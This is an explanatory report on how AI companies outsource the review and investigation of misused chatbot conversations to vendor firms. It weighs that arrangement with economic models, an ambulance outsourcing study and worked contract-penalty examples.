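# Outsourcing AI misuse investigation to contractors and what it does to oversight

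## How AI companies investigate misuse, and which parts contractors do

Misuse investigation means finding out whether someone has used an AI service against its provider's rules or the law, who did it and how, and deciding what to do about it. All the large chatbot providers do it. Software scans conversations for signs of fraud, hacking, child abuse and other forbidden uses, and people read some of what it flags. The provider may then do nothing, warn the user, close the account or go to the police.

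Some of these readers are employees of the AI company. Others work for a *vendor*, an outside firm whose own staff do the work under contract. The AI company that hires the vendor is called the *principal*. Large vendors are often called business process outsourcing (BPO) firms because they also run customer support and back offices for their clients. Social media companies were paying vendors to judge posts before chatbots arrived, and much of the evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from that industry.

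Oversight depends on this work because reading flagged conversations is one of the main ways an AI company learns what people do with its models. When a vendor reads them, people at another firm are the first to learn some of this.

### One case from flag to ban

In an invented case, a man opens an account with a chatbot and asks it to write love letters in the voice of a widowed engineer on an oil platform. Over three weeks he pastes in replies from a 63-year-old woman, asks for warmer answers and has the chatbot translate her messages. Then he asks for a letter saying that customs officers are holding the engineer's tools and that he needs $2,400 by Friday. This is a romance scam, a fraud in which the swindler courts the victim before asking for money. Google, for example, uses software and human review to look for frauds and scams, among other misuses, under its *Generative AI Prohibited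 Use Policy*.

The case begins with a *flag*, a signal that a conversation or account may break the rules. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, last updated in May 2026, the company's flags come from classifiers (software that sorts content into categories, such as harmful and harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognizes copies of known files. The company also acts on reports from users and outsiders. In this case, a classifier scores the customs letter as probable fraud, but a complaint from the woman's daughter could also have raised the flag.

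A flag is only a suspicion, since a novelist or a bank training its staff to spot fraud might ask for the same letter. The conversation goes into a queue for a *reviewer*, who judges single flagged items against written rules. She finds the rule on fraud and checks whether the text fits it. She records "fraud" because the conversation includes pasted replies from a real woman, which a novelist would be unlikely to have. That judgement is a *label*, and it often has two uses: the company acts on it against the account, and it may also train the next version of the classifier on it.

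A second program may review flagged material before a person does. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and others to businesses through its Azure cloud, added AI review to its published description of abuse monitoring in November 2024. By default, AI models now check the flagged samples. Microsoft may bring in a person when the automated result in a complex case is too uncertain, or when automated review is unavailable. The person then confirms or corrects the result, following set guidelines.

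An *investigator*, by contrast, connects many items, accounts and outside facts into a case. He starts from the fraud label, searches for the oil platform story and finds it in eleven accounts, most of which share a payment card or a phone. Reviewers had already read a flagged letter in four of the eleven and reasonably recorded "no violation", because a love letter breaks no rule. He learns from sources outside the company's data that the engineer's photograph belongs to a Danish dentist, and that the phone number in the letters already appears in complaints on a consumer website. He now knows of a crew, a method and perhaps a dozen victims, and he could not have learned any of this from a single conversation.

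Meta (2026) gives an example of the same difference in an announcement about enforcement on Facebook and Instagram. Someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. According to Meta, each change looks harmless in isolation to a person reviewing the account, but its newer AI systems identified the combination as a takeover. So software can do some of the linking, and Microsoft automates a similar step. Its system scores customers on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behavior looks intentional, as when a customer keeps trying to get around the model's safeguards.

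The same person can do both queue work and investigation. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* asks for someone who is comfortable moving between the two and who also designs the workflows. The tasks differ in how much the person has to look at and how far the rules can determine the answer.

After an investigation, the provider decides how to respond. OpenAI may warn a user, restrict what the user can share, or limit or end access to its products, depending on legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. A warning suits a user who broke a rule by mistake, but it would prompt the oil platform crew to change their wording, so the provider closes all eleven accounts at once. It decides separately whether to go to the police, based on what it knows about the victims and the danger to them. Meta plans to give more of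 its enforcement to software but still wants people to play a key role in reports to law enforcement and in appeals against disabled accounts. One of the eleven accounts belongs to a flatmate who had only borrowed the phone. He appeals, and if the provider accepts his appeal, it restores the account.

In the last step, the findings go back into the rules and the classifier. The policy team adds an example to the rules, stating that love letters under a false identity, with a real person's replies pasted in, count as fraud even before anyone mentions money. Engineers add the labels, including the four corrected ones, to the classifier's training data, and the classifier may then flag the next such crew in its first week. Without the corrections, it would have learned from those four labels that such letters are harmless.

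Not every service reuses data in this way. Google's *Abuse monitoring* promises developers who use its Gemini models through a programming interface (API) that the company will use the logged data only to enforce its policies and never to train a model. For the consumer chatbot, however, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among the purposes for which the company processes chats.

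When a vendor's staff take over part of this chain, the AI company can lose institutional memory, because the people who remember how four harmless-looking letters turned out to be the work of one crew are employed by another firm and may leave it. Labels can also get worse or better, since reviewers work to a contract's targets and at a distance from the people who wrote the rules. If a reviewer misses a dangerous conversation or an innocent user loses an account, it can be unclear who is responsible, because each firm can blame the other. The wellbeing of the people who read violent or sexual material also comes to depend on an employer that the AI company chose and pays but does not run.

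### Who reads flagged conversations at each company

No large AI company publishes a full account of which firm does which step of a misuse investigation, so outsiders have to rely on documents written for other purposes, mainly privacy terms, lists of sub-processors and job advertisements.

A *sub-processor* is an outside firm that handles customers' data on a company's behalf and that the company discloses to its business customers. Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, customers give OpenAI general authorization to use the firms on its list, and OpenAI agrees to notify them of changes. Because the list is tied to a contract, it is good evidence of which firms may handle data, for what stated purpose and in which countries. But each entry has only a name, the products, a location and a few words such as "customer support", so the list is poor evidence of anything more detailed.

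OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of July 9, 2026 names two vendors for "moderation of content", TaskUs in the Philippines and Accenture in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Both are outsourcing companies that also do customer support for OpenAI. A third firm, Cinder, supplies the moderation software platform. OpenAI was already using TaskUs for moderation in the Philippines by the spring of 2025, according to its *Sub processor list April 2025 update* (2025). When OpenAI's models flag content as a violation, OpenAI may share samples of it with these firms "to assist OpenAI in its review and enforcement", and the platform keeps the samples only during the review.

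The list covers consumer accounts only for web pages that Plus and Pro subscribers make with a feature called ChatGPT Sites. The two vendors moderate content for customers of the API and ChatGPT Business. For ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, TaskUs moderates only GPTs, which are customized versions of the chatbot. If a GPT is private, the customer has to start the process, for instance by reporting it.

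The list therefore doesn't cover the romance scammer, who has an ordinary account. For users like him, OpenAI says only that "our team" may review flagged content, which may or may not include a vendor's staff. It would be odd for OpenAI to have two vendors ready for this work and use them only for business customers, but the list doesn't show whether they also review other users' content.

Job advertisements fill some of the gaps. Companies write them to attract people who know the trade, so they describe duties in more detail than privacy notices do. But a company may advertise for work it has not yet set up.

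OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations* plans staffing across employees and business process outsourcing (BPO) firms and determines "the right balance of automation, BPO, and FTE support" (an FTE is a full-time employee). The manager also monitors vendors' performance against their targets, oversees how cases are escalated to someone with more authority or expertise, and makes sure that what reviewers learn improves policy and detection. Vendors are clearly a normal part of human review in this unit. OpenAI calls the post the first of its kind there, so its system for managing vendors was still new.

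In OpenAI's job advertisements, a senior analyst, an employee with at least eight years of experience, leads "sensitive investigations" and looks for patterns across user reports, conversations and escalated cases. OpenAI lists experience with vendor operations as desirable but not required for that post. The two advertisements suggest that vendors staff the queues while employees lead the investigations, though vendor staff may do some of the investigative work under an employee's direction.

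A different OpenAI program is easy to mistake for misuse review. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarize what the user seems to want from a prompt, then rate and criticize several possible answers. Their work is meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, for example by making them less flattering. Cox states that this is separate from the safety measures under which OpenAI reviews the chats of users who plan to hurt others.

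The two kinds of reading overlap because an instruction guide tells the contractors to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns". A Project Lily contractor who came upon the customs letter could therefore flag it. But the job is to grade the chatbot, and nothing in the report suggests that contractors decide what happens to the user. They do not see usernames either, although a summary of the user's earlier chats sometimes accompanies a prompt. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

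The best evidence on misuse review at Anthropic is again in job advertisements. In 2026 the company advertised for an *Enforcement Operations Lead* to manage its relationships with content moderation vendors, from bringing them in to checking the quality of their work. The lead also helps set the service levels (the contract's targets for things like speed and accuracy) and writes the operating procedures for "all vendor-executed review workflows". The advertisement calls for some caution because its opening paragraph describes a different job, an analyst who tests models before and after launch, so the text seems to come from more than one source. But the vendor duties are detailed and fit the title.

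A second Anthropic post, *Vendor and Contract Manager, Safeguards*, is in the team that enforces the company's rules. The manager oversees outside firms that provide verification, threat intelligence, process outsourcing and evaluations of models' capabilities. Threat intelligence firms track criminals and hostile groups and sell what they learn. In the romance scam, such a firm might have supplied the link to the dentist's photograph or to the complaints about the phone number. So at least some of the material for Anthropic's investigations may come from outside, even if its own staff put the cases together. The advertisement doesn't name the firms or specify which processes Anthropic outsources.

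Anthropic's list of sub-processors does not resolve this. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives successive versions of companies' terms, captured the list twice in July 2026. None of the twenty firms on it has content moderation as its purpose. Nutun in South Africa and Boldr in Canada provide user support. Sift and Arkose Labs detect fraud and abuse, as do Persona and Yoti, which also check users' identities.

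There is no good evidence that Nutun reviews flagged conversations. ConductAtlas' complete captures give Nutun's purpose as user support, and so does a separate capture from June 2026, StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*. One ConductAtlas page, *Nutun as Trust and Safety Subprocessor*, instead lists Nutun as a vendor for trust and safety, the industry's name for enforcement work of this kind. But the site rates its confidence in that entry as low and notes that its copy of the source document broke off before the full entry for Nutun. The text the page presents as a quotation has bracketed placeholders where the location and products should be.

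The advertisements mention moderation vendors, but Anthropic's list has none. A similar gap at OpenAI can be explained by its list covering only business products, but Anthropic's list includes the free and paid consumer versions of Claude. The vendors may have started after July, or Anthropic may list their work under a broader heading. Anthropic's privacy help pages describe "safety-related review" as an internal process that may take place in any country where it or its affiliates operate. This suggests that its own staff do the work, but it doesn't rule out vendors.

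Microsoft promises that its human reviewers are "authorized Microsoft employees". The current wording dates from October 2025 and covers the OpenAI models on Azure and others that Microsoft sells directly. The reviewers work on secured computers and retrieve individual requests, and a team manager has to approve the access each time. For models running in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. Microsoft has similar terms for preview versions of its AI features.

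Who reads a flagged conversation can therefore depend on where a company buys the OpenAI model. If the company builds its product on OpenAI's own API, the conversation may go to TaskUs in the Philippines, and if it buys the model through Azure, only a Microsoft employee may read it. Azure customers with very sensitive data can apply to have human review switched off, so some have no human reader. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" in that case, which implies that human readers catch errors the software makes.

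Google's practice varies by product. For the consumer Gemini apps, people review chats to improve the answers and to deal with rule violations. The reviewers include trained staff of service providers, but Google does not say whether those staff do both kinds of review. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, so a service provider's reviewer could label the customs letter as fraud but could hardly find the other ten accounts.

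Google's wording for its developer products is closer to Microsoft's. Only authorized employees may read flagged prompts from the Gemini API, and Google keeps prompts and responses for 55 days to look for violations. Google's own employees also assess flagged prompts in its cloud business, where customers who have signed a master agreement are exempt from human review by default.

Google Cloud also sells models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the most capable of these, Google and the model's maker both run automated tools over the logs. Customers who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must allow Google to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Two companies may therefore hold parts of the same investigation before any vendor is involved.

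The available evidence on Meta concerns its social networks. The company has paid moderators from firms like Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on vendors and more on AI, deploying each system once it consistently outperforms current methods. Meta says that in early tests the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It says they also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta does not explain how it measured any of this. The announcement does not cover misuse of its chatbot, Meta AI, so it is evidence of where outsourced moderation may be heading, but not of who reads flagged chats.

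Less information is available about xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, than about the other companies. ConductAtlas' *Data shared with contracted service providers* quotes xAI's May 2026 privacy policy, which says the company shares personal information with service providers for purposes that include "support and safety monitoring". The quoted text does not name the providers. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that studies large AI models, also quotes xAI's terms on disclosure to "contracted service providers", in a passage about user feedback on answers. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* allowed a limited number of "authorized personnel" to review users' content for purposes that included investigating security incidents. Safety monitoring could be done by human reviewers or software, and "personnel" could include contractors.

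### What the companies do not publish

None of these documents gives the number of people who review misuse at the vendors or the AI companies. The only similar figure is Cox's "hundreds", which refers to Project Lily. OpenAI's list shows that Accenture may process data in three countries, but not how many people do the work there, what share of flagged conversations they read, or how many flagged conversations no human sees.

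Neither document gives error rates either. Anthropic wants someone to evaluate the quality of its vendors' output and OpenAI wants someone to oversee its vendors' performance, so both companies presumably have such figures or plan to collect them. Outsiders cannot tell how often a vendor's reviewer and an employee would label the same conversation differently, or how many bans the companies reverse on appeal.

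The hardest thing to establish is whether vendors investigate misuse or only review content. Most of the evidence suggests they only review. OpenAI shares samples of flagged content, which is enough for a reviewer but much less than an investigator needs. Google separates the chat from the account before a service provider sees it, Anthropic's advertisement describes vendors carrying out review workflows, and the OpenAI job that includes leading investigations is for an employee. Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic has threat intelligence vendors, and the vague phrase "process outsourcing" could cover anything from sorting complaints to building whole cases. The most likely arrangement is that vendors mostly label single items while employees assemble the cases, but no company has confirmed this.

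## Deciding which work to give to a vendor

An AI company could employ all its reviewers and investigators itself, or it could have a vendor handle everything from the first flag to the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably settled somewhere in between. According to Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), companies that need people to process data for AI systems consider how much data there is, how confidential it is, and which languages and skills the work requires. Flagged conversations are numerous, which favors a vendor, but they are also private, which favors employees, so these criteria don't settle who should review them.

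### The argument over outsourced moderation

Social media companies faced this choice first, and *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) describes how Facebook made it. Around 2009, twelve employees moderated the site using a single page of rules. By 2010 they could not keep up with the complaints, and Facebook turned to vendors. Dave Willner, one of the twelve, remembers little debate about the move, which he calls "strictly a business-ops decision", based on cost and flexibility. By 2020 about 15,000 people were reviewing posts on Facebook and Instagram, and vendors employed the overwhelming majority of them.

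Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to hire their moderators directly. Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president in charge of its outsourced operations, replied that big companies routinely outsource work outside their core expertise, such as the back office of the finance department. Vendors provided Facebook with people who were fluent in dozens of languages and worked in nearly every time zone. They could also move staff quickly, as they did when turmoil in Hong Kong and Iran brought a wave of reports.

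Barrett answered that Facebook could hire employees around the world and put them in its own offices. That would cost more, but the company had made $18.5 billion in profit in 2019. His answer deals with languages and night shifts, which are reasons to hire abroad but not to hire through another firm. It works less well for surges. If a new scam in Vietnamese fills an AI company's queue for two months, a vendor can supply forty Vietnamese speakers and then move them to another client's work. An AI company that hired them itself would have to recruit forty people and soon lay most of them off.

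A vendor supplies only the languages its client pays for. In 2020 Facebook's moderators together understood a little over 50 languages, while the site supported more than 100. During the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, Facebook had at most a few Burmese-speaking moderators, who worked for vendors outside the country.

Barrett cites Myanmar in his case against outsourcing. He argues that companies that treat moderation as peripheral neglect distant countries, give poor care to the people who watch violent material, and create workplaces where careful judgment is difficult. One of his examples is Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL, a vendor in Dublin. In his first year, Zaicev worked in Facebook's own building, judged 60 to 80 items a day and could consult Facebook's experts on the region. He then moved to a building run by CPL, where his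 target rose to 350 a day. He says his supervisors there "didn't know the slurs, the political tensions" or the terrorist groups, and the quality of the work fell.

CPL employed Zaicev in both buildings, so his first year was not direct employment, though Barrett treats it as a glimpse of what that would be like. The workload and his distance from people who knew the subject did change, but a principal could correct both without ending the contract.

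Another objection is that outsourcing helps companies avoid responsibility. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that it is "a way to achieve plausible deniability". Chandra nearly illustrated her point when he said that Facebook's partners direct the reviewers' daily work and Facebook does not.

Barrett's evidence has limits. All three companies refused to let him visit a moderation site, so he relied heavily on former moderators, some of whom were suing Facebook. He discloses in *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House* that he later filed an affidavit for the plaintiffs in a case against Facebook in Nairobi. Mark Zuckerberg conceded that Facebook's moderators get more than one decision in ten wrong, but that figure does not separate employees from vendors' staff.

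The effects of outsourcing are also hard to separate from those of underspending. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society, and traces moderation's failures partly to chronic underinvestment in user safety. A company that spends too little on its vendors might also spend too little on employees.

### Why a contractor may cut too far

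Barrett argues that moderation is too central to Facebook's business to outsource. Economists use a different test: whether the principal can write down what it wants. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) turns this test into a model. The paper is about governments and private prisons, but its reasoning also applies to an AI company that hires a vendor for its fraud queue.

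Suppose the contract requires a label on every flagged conversation within a day but does not specify how much of the conversation the reviewer must read, because nobody could settle that in advance for every case. The vendor's manager can put effort *e* into finding savings, for example by hiring cheaper reviewers or having them read only the flagged message. This effort saves *c(e)* and does harm *b(e)* through missed scams and wrongful bans. The vendor and its client can both see the harm, but neither can prove it to a court, so they cannot put a price on it in the contract.

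With everything measured in dollars, the net gain from cutting costs is *c(e) − b(e) − e*. It is largest when the last dollar of effort brings exactly one dollar of saving after subtracting the harm:

*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*

Here *c′(e)* is the extra saving from one more dollar of effort and *b′(e)* is the extra harm. The contractor keeps the savings and ignores the harm, so it continues until

*c′(e) = 1*

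Each further cut saves less than the one before, so the contractor cuts too far before it stops.

An employee needs her employer's approval for any change, and an employer who cares about the harm will consider it before approving. But she has less reason to look for savings, because she and her employer split the gain and the employer could carry out part of her idea without her. If *λ* is the share of the gain that depends on keeping her, she stops adding effort *e* when *(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1*. Since *λ* is at most one, she always puts too little effort into finding savings.

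Suppose the amounts are in thousands of dollars a month, with *c(e) = 20√e*, *b(e) = e* and *λ = ½*.

| Who decides | Effort | Saving | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best possible choice | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Contractor | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Employee | 4 | 40 | 4 | 32 |

The contractor saves twice as much as it should, and the harm and effort cancel out the whole gain. The employee hardly looks for savings and still does better. Mistakes in a spam queue are less serious, so the harm might be only a quarter as large, giving *b(e) = e/4*. The best possible gain is then 80. The contractor makes the same cuts as before but now produces a gain of 75, compared with about 40 for the employee.

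Effort can also improve quality, for instance by finding a better way to recognize scams. The contractor has to negotiate a higher price for an improvement and, in the model, ends up with half its value, while the employee gets *λ/2* of it, here a quarter. If effort on quality has the same returns curve as effort on savings, it adds a net 75 with the contractor and about 44 with the employee. The totals for the fraud queue are then 75 and 76, practically a tie, so a vendor's improvements can make up for a good deal of its cost cutting.

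In the model, a contractor is the better choice when cutting costs does little harm, or when there is little cost to cut and employees have weak incentives to improve anything. Employees are the better choice when the harm from cutting costs almost cancels the savings, provided that quality improvements matter little or that employees have nearly as much incentive as the contractor to make them. Costs in the model are always lower with a contractor, but quality may be higher or lower.

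Whether to give work to a vendor depends partly on how well the client can specify it in advance, not just on how important it is. Hart and colleagues would have governments buy weapons from private firms, despite their importance, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform. They would keep foreign policy in-house because nobody can foresee what it will require, and a contractor could demand a high price for every change of course. Misuse investigation has some of the same problem, since an investigator who finds one payment card behind eleven accounts has to do work that no one planned the day before.

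The model fits AI companies imperfectly because it assumes that the contractor controls how the work gets done. Tighanimine and colleagues point out that clients of outsourcing firms set the specifications and have a say in how the vendor carries them out. A vendor whose reviewers work on a platform chosen by the AI company has fewer ways to save money at the expense of quality than a private prison has. But the vendor still decides whom to hire and how hard to try to keep them.

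A more serious difference is that the government in the basic model cares about everyone affected. When a reviewer misses a romance scam, the 63-year-old woman bears most of the harm and the AI company bears only part of it. Using employees instead of a vendor protects her only as far as the company cares what happens to her. If it doesn't care, its own managers may approve the same cuts a vendor would make.

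### A test on ambulances

According to the model, a contractor will do well on whatever the contract measures and may do badly on the rest. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) tested this using more than a million ambulance dispatches from 2009 to 2016 in Stockholm County, where private firms work alongside a public provider.

Patients there cannot choose an ambulance. Dispatchers send one based on distance and availability, regardless of who owns it. But the private firms mostly serve the suburbs, where patients are younger, so a simple comparison would mislead. Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore compared people who had called from the same small area, about 190 by 130 meters, and adjusted for the year, month and urgency of the call. Within each area, whether a private or a public ambulance comes depends largely on which is free and near. The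 two groups of patients were similar. Of 36 characteristics, such as age and earlier illnesses, only two differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

The contracts allowed the county to fine firms whose crews were slow to set out, and the county also monitored how long crews took to reach the patient. No fine depended on the patient's health. Private crews responded 8 seconds sooner and arrived about a minute sooner, each an improvement of roughly 8 percent. But their patients' risk of dying within three years was 0.42 percentage points higher, against an average of 31 percent. Knutsson and Tyrefors calculate that about 420 more of each year's patients died within three years because a private ambulance came.

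The most likely explanation is what the crews did on arrival. Private crews left 32 percent more patients at home and were 35 percent more likely to record a vague diagnosis such as "general other". They diagnosed heart disease and strokes less often, though not cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss. The private firms lost about 21 percent of their staff a year, compared with 13 percent at the public provider, and their staff worked longer hours, probably for lower hourly pay. Knutsson and Tyrefors conclude that the firms saved money at the expense of staff quality. Their evidence for this is less direct than their evidence on deaths, and some of the differences in staff skills are statistically weak.

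Private ambulances cost 93.90 euros an hour and public ones 116.70, so outsourcing saved the county about 6.2 million euros a year. Even on conservative assumptions, the years of life lost were worth about 10 million euros.

Recording "no violation" is the reviewer's equivalent of leaving the patient at home. It is quick and meets a deadline, and if it is wrong, nobody may find out for months. The private ambulances also did more harm to patients with no recent hospital visits, about whom crews had less information. Reviewers had the same difficulty with the four love letters that looked harmless until someone connected the accounts.

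The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI companies. The study compares a single public provider with two or three firms, while an AI company and its vendor are usually both for-profit. An AI company can also reread a sample of finished conversations, which is easier than examining every patient an ambulance crew left at home. Its contract can therefore cover some of the harm that would otherwise stay hidden. *Procure Better*, a follow-up project at IFN, the Swedish research institute where both economists work, examines whether better contracts would have helped in Stockholm by studying a later change in the county's requirements for ambulance firms.

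Outsourcing has gone better in Swedish elderly care. A 2016 study by Bergman and colleagues, which the blog Healthcare Economist summarizes, found that death rates fell after municipalities opened elderly care to private firms. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that these results may differ from those for ambulances because people can choose a nursing home but not an ambulance. Misuse review is more like the ambulance case, because neither the victim of a scam nor a user who loses his account chose who read the conversation.

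### AI review as a third option

When the pandemic closed offices in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter tried to do without most of their moderators. They relied more on software and warned that it would make mistakes. Facebook's systems, set to catch profiteers, flagged volunteers who were making masks for doctors and nurses. Zuckerberg assigned the most sensitive material, including suicide, child exploitation and terrorist propaganda, to full-time employees. Barrett took this as a sign that Zuckerberg trusted them more than vendors' staff. The choice may also have been practical, since the companies worried about security and privacy if vendors' staff worked from home.

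AI models have improved greatly since then. In its March 2026 announcement that it would rely less on vendors, Meta wrote that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier enforcement covered about 80 languages. The new systems can also add capacity in any language as needed. Chandra had claimed much the same advantages for vendors. If software can cover languages and night shifts and add capacity at lower cost, it replaces vendors before it replaces employees. Meta intends to strengthen its internal workforce at the same time.

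Meta wants software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would also spare people from looking at it. The company also wants to use software where offenders keep changing their tactics, as drug sellers and scammers do. When a tactic changes, a vendor has to retrain hundreds of reviewers, while engineers can give a model new instructions in an afternoon. In a broader test outside the laboratory, Meta's system for detecting fake shopping sites cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by a modest 7 percent.

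Among AI companies, OpenAI describes the choice most directly, in a job advertisement for an *Analytics & Automation Lead, User Safety & Risk Operations*. The lead has to work out where automation would make reviews faster and more consistent, and where "human judgment and strong quality controls must remain central". Projects include sorting and routing cases, grouping similar ones and helping reviewers make decisions. OpenAI also wants human review of the work it gives to AI, and a fallback in case the system fails. The advertisement does not say which kinds of misuse people should continue to handle.

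AI review solves part of the problem in the economists' model because a company that runs the software itself decides how much of each conversation the AI reads, and can change this without renegotiating a contract. The company can still cut costs too far, for example by switching to a cheaper AI model. A tired reviewer misses one customs letter, but an AI that fails to recognize that kind of letter may miss every one until someone notices.

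Meta still wants people involved in appeals and police reports. There are also good reasons to keep people on cases that depend on facts outside the company's data, and on cases too rare to provide enough examples for testing the software. Someone also has to check the AI's labels against human judgments.

Once software handles the easy cases, the remaining human work is harder to describe in a contract, so under the model there is a growing case for giving it to employees. Vendors remain useful for sudden surges, for languages the software handles poorly, and as a reserve when it fails. They may also be the best way to cover the overnight hours with someone who can recognize an emergency and wake the employee who decides what to do.

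The table sorts six tasks by these considerations. The last column is a judgment from the evidence above and not any company's policy.

| Task | How well a contract can specify quality | Harm of an error | Context needed | Best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam review | Well | Small, and usually reversible | The message and how often the account sends it | Software, with a vendor checking samples |
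| Graphic images | Fairly well, through written rules and examples | Moderate; severe if a child is involved | Usually the image and its caption | Software, with a vendor for unclear images and employees for suspected child abuse |
| Fraud in a single conversation | Partly; a contract can set a deadline but not how carefully someone reads | A victim's savings, or an innocent user's account | The whole conversation | Software and a vendor, with employees rereading a sample |
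| A fraud crew using many accounts | Poorly, because each step depends on the last | Many victims, and bans on bystanders | Linked accounts, payments and outside sources | Employees, with software to find the links |
| Threats of suicide or violence | Poorly, apart from the speed of the first response | Possibly a death within hours | The user's earlier messages, location and local emergency services | Software and a vendor to spot them at any hour, employees to decide |
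| Suspected weapons work | Very poorly; cases are rare and experts may disagree | Possibly mass casualties | Scientific expertise, the user's identity and purpose, and sometimes secret information | Employees with specialist knowledge, with software to raise the flag |

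## Writing the contract and setting targets

An AI company that outsources its fraud queue can't write a contract that spells out how carefully the vendor should read every conversation. Instead, it pays for something it can count, such as hours worked or cases closed, and adds targets for speed and accuracy.

AI companies do not publish their contracts with moderation vendors. The most detailed public description of how one of them manages a vendor is OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Support Vendor Manager*, which concerns customer support. The manager sets performance targets, reviews results with the vendor weekly and quarterly, and draws up a recovery plan when the vendor falls behind. Anthropic wants its enforcement lead to plan capacity with its moderation vendors.

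### What each term rewards

A vendor that charges by the hour earns the same whether its reviewer reads two conversations in that hour or ten. It has no reason to rush her, but no reason to help her work faster either, and a long queue means more hours to bill. A vendor that charges by the case gains from better tools and training, but also from having reviewers read less of each conversation. If every case has the same price, it will want to do the short ones first.

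Clients who pay by the hour often protect themselves by setting a target for handling time, the average number of minutes a reviewer spends on a case. The target brings back some of the pressure to rush that comes with paying per case. A reviewer who has used up her twelve minutes has a reason to close the conversation without checking whether the engineer's story appears elsewhere.

A turnaround target limits the time between flagging a case and labeling it. The target is worth having when a delay could hurt someone, such as a scam victim who has been told to send money by Friday. But if a new scam doubles the number of flags, the vendor can meet the target only by adding people or reading less of each case. The vendor may also leave overdue cases until last, because finishing them can't improve its score.

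An accuracy target is usually the percentage of audited labels on which the auditor must agree with the reviewer. If 3 percent of the conversations in a queue are fraud, a reviewer who records "no violation" every time is 97 percent accurate. The contract therefore needs separate targets for missed violations and for conversations wrongly labeled as violations.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* explains why a strong reward for one of these things can make a contract worse. Suppose a reviewer divides her attention between speed, *t₁*, which her employer can measure, and care, *t₂*, which it can't. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of speed. The burden of her effort, *C(t₁ + t₂)*, depends only on the total, and she will do some work even without a bonus.

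If *α* is zero, she doesn't mind how she divides her attention, so she divides it as her employer asks. If *α* is even slightly above zero, moving attention from care to speed raises her pay with no extra effort, so she stops being careful altogether. When the work is worthless without care, the best contract in this version of the model pays no bonus for speed, even though speed is easy to measure. Real reviewers take some pride in their work and would not abandon care entirely. But the Stockholm ambulance crews, who arrived sooner and left more patients at home, behaved much as the model predicts.

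### How large a penalty has to be

A client that wants to pay by the case can try to encourage careful work by fining the vendor for errors. In an invented example, a vendor earns $4 for each closed case and pays its reviewers $18 an hour. A careful reviewer closes 5 cases an hour and gets 4 percent of them wrong, while a hasty one closes 10 and gets 12 percent wrong. Before any fines, the vendor makes $2 an hour from the careful reviewer and $22 from the hasty one.

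The AI company audits 2 percent of cases and charges a penalty *F* for each error it finds. The vendor's hourly profit is then

*careful: 5 × 4 − 18 − (5 × 0.04 × 0.02)F = 2 − 0.004F*

*hasty: 10 × 4 − 18 − (10 × 0.12 × 0.02)F = 22 − 0.024F*

Careful work is more profitable only if *2 − 0.004F > 22 − 0.024F*, so *F* must exceed $1,000, which is 250 times the price of a case. The penalty has to be so large because each hour of haste brings in an extra $20 and causes just one extra error, which the auditors have a one in fifty chance of finding.

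Even careful reviewers make mistakes, so with a $1,000 penalty the vendor also loses $2 an hour whether it rushes or takes care, and no vendor would sign. Raising the price to cover the loss gives the vendor more reason to rush, so the penalty has to rise too. The client can instead penalize only errors above 4 percent, the rate for careful reviewers.

Auditing more cases lowers the penalty needed. If the company audits a share *a* of cases, *F* must exceed *20/a*, so auditing 20 percent lowers that threshold to $100. The careful vendor's expected fines stay the same, but auditing costs more. If an auditor costs $60 an hour and needs twelve minutes per case, auditing 2 percent adds 24 cents to the cost of each case in the queue, and auditing 20 percent adds $2.40.

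Paying by the hour changes the vendor's incentives most. If the client pays $20 an hour, the vendor earns $2 before fines whether it works quickly or carefully, so any penalty makes careful work more profitable.

| Contract | Penalty per detected error that makes care pay | Careful vendor's hourly profit at about that penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| $4 a case, 2% audited | Over $1,000 | −$2 |
| $5 a case, 2% audited | Over $1,250 | $2 |
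| $4 a case, 20% audited | Over $100 | −$2 |
| $4 a case, 2% audited, errors up to 4% forgiven | Over $1,250 | $2 |
| $20 an hour, 2% audited | Any | Almost $2 |

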